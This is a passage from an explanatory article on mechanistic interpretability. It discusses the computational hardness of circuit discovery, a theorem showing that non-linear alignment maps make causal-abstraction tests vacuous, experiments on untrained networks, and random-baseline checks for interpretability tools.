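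XOR is especially open to this criticism because it has only four possible inputs, and many different programs give the same outputs for all four. Some of the circuits presumably differ only in a connection that hardly matters. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit remained when they kept only the simplest. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network. But a circuit that perfectly matches the network's behavior isn't enough to show whether the network computes a particular intermediate value.

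The difficulty arises partly because a network can contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls *overdetermination*. If either of two components can produce the behaviour without the other, removing just one has no effect, so a method that tests them separately will discard both.

Testing every combination of components would solve this, but there are too many. A network with 100 components has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible circuits, and a language model has far more components. Méloux and colleagues cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham for the conclusion that exhaustive search is intractable in complex models.

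Even checking a single circuit can be hard. Take any Boolean circuit D and build a network that computes

x OR D(y),

where x is one bit and y is a string of bits. The proposed circuit is the single path from x to the output. It reproduces the network on every input exactly when D never outputs 1, and certifying that is among the hardest problems in coNP. There is probably no efficient method that always works.

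Researchers avoid this difficulty by testing circuits on a sample of inputs, though a circuit can pass the test and still be wrong on rare inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, but the worst-case problem remains hard for any general method.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

*Causal abstraction*, the theory behind interchange interventions, treats a network as an implementation of an algorithm if swaps in the network have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm. Since a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They swap those numbers between runs, invert the map to get activations again, and let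 the network continue.

Most researchers use only linear maps, but the theory allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
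3. From every layer, and for each possible answer, there are activations that make the network prefer that answer to all others, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with at least one place to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's.

Given these assumptions, the theorem states that an alignment map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy exists for any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, however it reaches them. The fifth assumption requires the answers to match. The result also covers swaps in several variables at once, as long as the values come from running the network on real inputs, possibly with earlier swaps.

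The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Suppose the map turns a layer's activations into two numbers, one for a variable and one spare. Only countably many sets of activations can occur, and there are far more real numbers than that, so we can give each set its own serial number and use it for both numbers. Input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 42 becomes (42, 42). Either number identifies the input, and therefore the value the variable should have.

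Suppose we now swap the first number from input 42 into the run on input 17. The result is (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces, so we can still choose which activations this pair maps back to. The algorithm predicts some answer for this swap, say "yes". By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network answer "yes". There are uncountably many of them, so we can pick one that no other pair uses, which keeps the map invertible. We do the same for every other pair.

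If nothing is swapped, (17, 17) turns back into the original activations, and by the fifth assumption the network gives the right answer. The spare number records the original input, so later layers still have the information they need. The same construction then works for the next layer.

The finished map is a lookup table with the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. The network only has to be able to give each answer when it receives suitable activations. As a result, the test would find readable intermediate steps even in a network that had memorised coin tosses. An algorithm that first determines whether an athlete's surname starts with a vowel and then looks up the answer would also pass, given a suitable map.

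Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is a form of extreme overfitting, and it relies on numbers with unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so it can't hold a separate serial number for every possible sentence. Some networks also violate the theorem's assumptions. For instance, different messages can produce the same activations in the last layers of the MD5 network. The theorem shows that the definition of causal abstraction needs a restriction, but it doesn't show how badly the test fails with maps that people can train.

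### Trained maps on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues investigated this with two tasks. In the first, the input is four groups of numbers, and the network has to determine whether the statements "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" are both true or both false. The natural algorithm determines whether each statement is true and compares the results. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and tried three kinds of map. The simplest used individual neurons, the next allowed linear combinations of neurons, and the most powerful was a neural network designed to be invertible.

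With linear maps, the natural algorithm fitted the early layers of the trained network well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the two truth values are present early and that the network has combined them by the third layer. With the powerful map, accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer indicated where the values were combined.

They then applied the maps to networks with random weights. In the first layer, the most complex map achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a yes-or-no task that the network could not do. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher accuracy.

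The second task uses language models. In the prompt, two people are introduced, for example Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learn this task, even when fully trained.

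The algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy when the map was powerful. In the 410-million-weight model, which begins to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

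The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they violate its fifth assumption. Their results can still be high because every test includes a swap. Without a swap, the map and its reverse cancel out, and the network gives its ordinary wrong answers. A random network carries enough information about the prompt for the map to work out the right name. After a swap, the reversed map can produce activations that push the random layers towards that name, so the map does the task.

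The maps were limited in what they could learn. One proposed algorithm for the first task copied the first group of numbers into its variable and did everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every map, apparently because even the most powerful one was too small. In the language task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on names that were not in their training, so they had learned something about those particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

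### What linear maps leave out

Restricting the maps to linear ones removes most of this freedom. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120 adjustable angles, far too few to hold an answer for every possible swap. The restriction also gives a clearer meaning to the claim that a layer has computed something. Like a linear probe, a linear map can't compute an XOR by itself, so it won't detect one before the network has computed it.

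But linear maps miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Suppose that a layer represents two quantities as a point in a plane, with one setting the angle and the other the distance from the centre. A linear map can swap the whole point but not the angle alone, even though the network might use the two quantities separately. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store information non-linearly.

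The third layer in the first task therefore has no clear interpretation. The linear map may have failed because the network no longer keeps the two truth values separate, or because it stores them in a non-linear form. A powerful map succeeds there, but it would probably succeed in either case. Researchers who use probes have argued for years about the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity without agreeing on a rule.

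Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the accuracy of linear maps followed the language model's performance, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

### Telling the failures apart

The simplest check is to run the same tool on the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends turning this into a statistical test. If the trained network gets a stronger result than every one of 20 random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the network, depending on what they want to rule out. These comparisons usually take little compute, because most don't require training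 a new network.

If a tool's explanation scores better on the trained network than on random copies, training made a difference, but the explanation can still be wrong. This comparison also doesn't help when a tool finds nothing. Researchers then need to test the tool on a network whose structure they know, such as the MD5 network or one of the networks that Adler and colleagues trained on Boolean formulas. Together, the two tests indicate whether the tool is more likely to report structure that isn't there or miss real structure.

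| Trained network | Random copies | Network with known structure | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure found | Just as much found | Structure found | It comes from the inputs, the architecture or the tool |
| Structure found | Much less found | Structure found | Training produced it |
| Nothing found | Nothing found | Structure found | This kind of structure is probably absent |
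| Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | The tool is too weak for the result to mean much |

The known network has to resemble the one in question. A tool that can find the algorithm in the MD5 network, where every bit has its own neuron, might still miss the same algorithm in a network that spreads each bit across hundreds of neurons. A fair comparison for the athlete lookup in Pythia would be a network that stores 1,500 facts using a readable index, such as a search through an alphabetical list, but packs the steps tightly into shared neurons. If Google DeepMind's tests missed that index, their failure to find one in Pythia would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

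Testing an explanation's predictions on new inputs is a good way to catch overfitting. The alignment maps were perfectly accurate on familiar names but failed on unfamiliar ones. The explanation should, however, be expected to predict the network's behavior rather than the correct answer. A correct account of a lookup table can't supply the sport of an athlete who isn't in the table, but it can predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar name, or after someone changes a weight, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

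The last check, like ARC's surprise accounting, compares the length of an explanation with the amount of behaviour it accounts for. XOR has four possible inputs, each with a one-bit answer, so 4 bits describe its complete behaviour. Specifying one of Méloux and colleagues' 45,543 interpretations takes more than 15 bits. The behaviour alone therefore cannot justify choosing one interpretation, and researchers would need a much richer set of interventions to do so.

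The length of an explanation includes any alignment map it uses. If the map needs thousands of weights to make a one-variable algorithm fit, most of the explanation is in the map. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a much more compact explanation. With n = 113, its formula and a handful of frequencies account for 12,769 answers, or about 87,000 bits. MD5 also has a short explanation, because a page of code accounts for its output on every message, even though flipping bits halfway through the computation makes all the bits look equally important.
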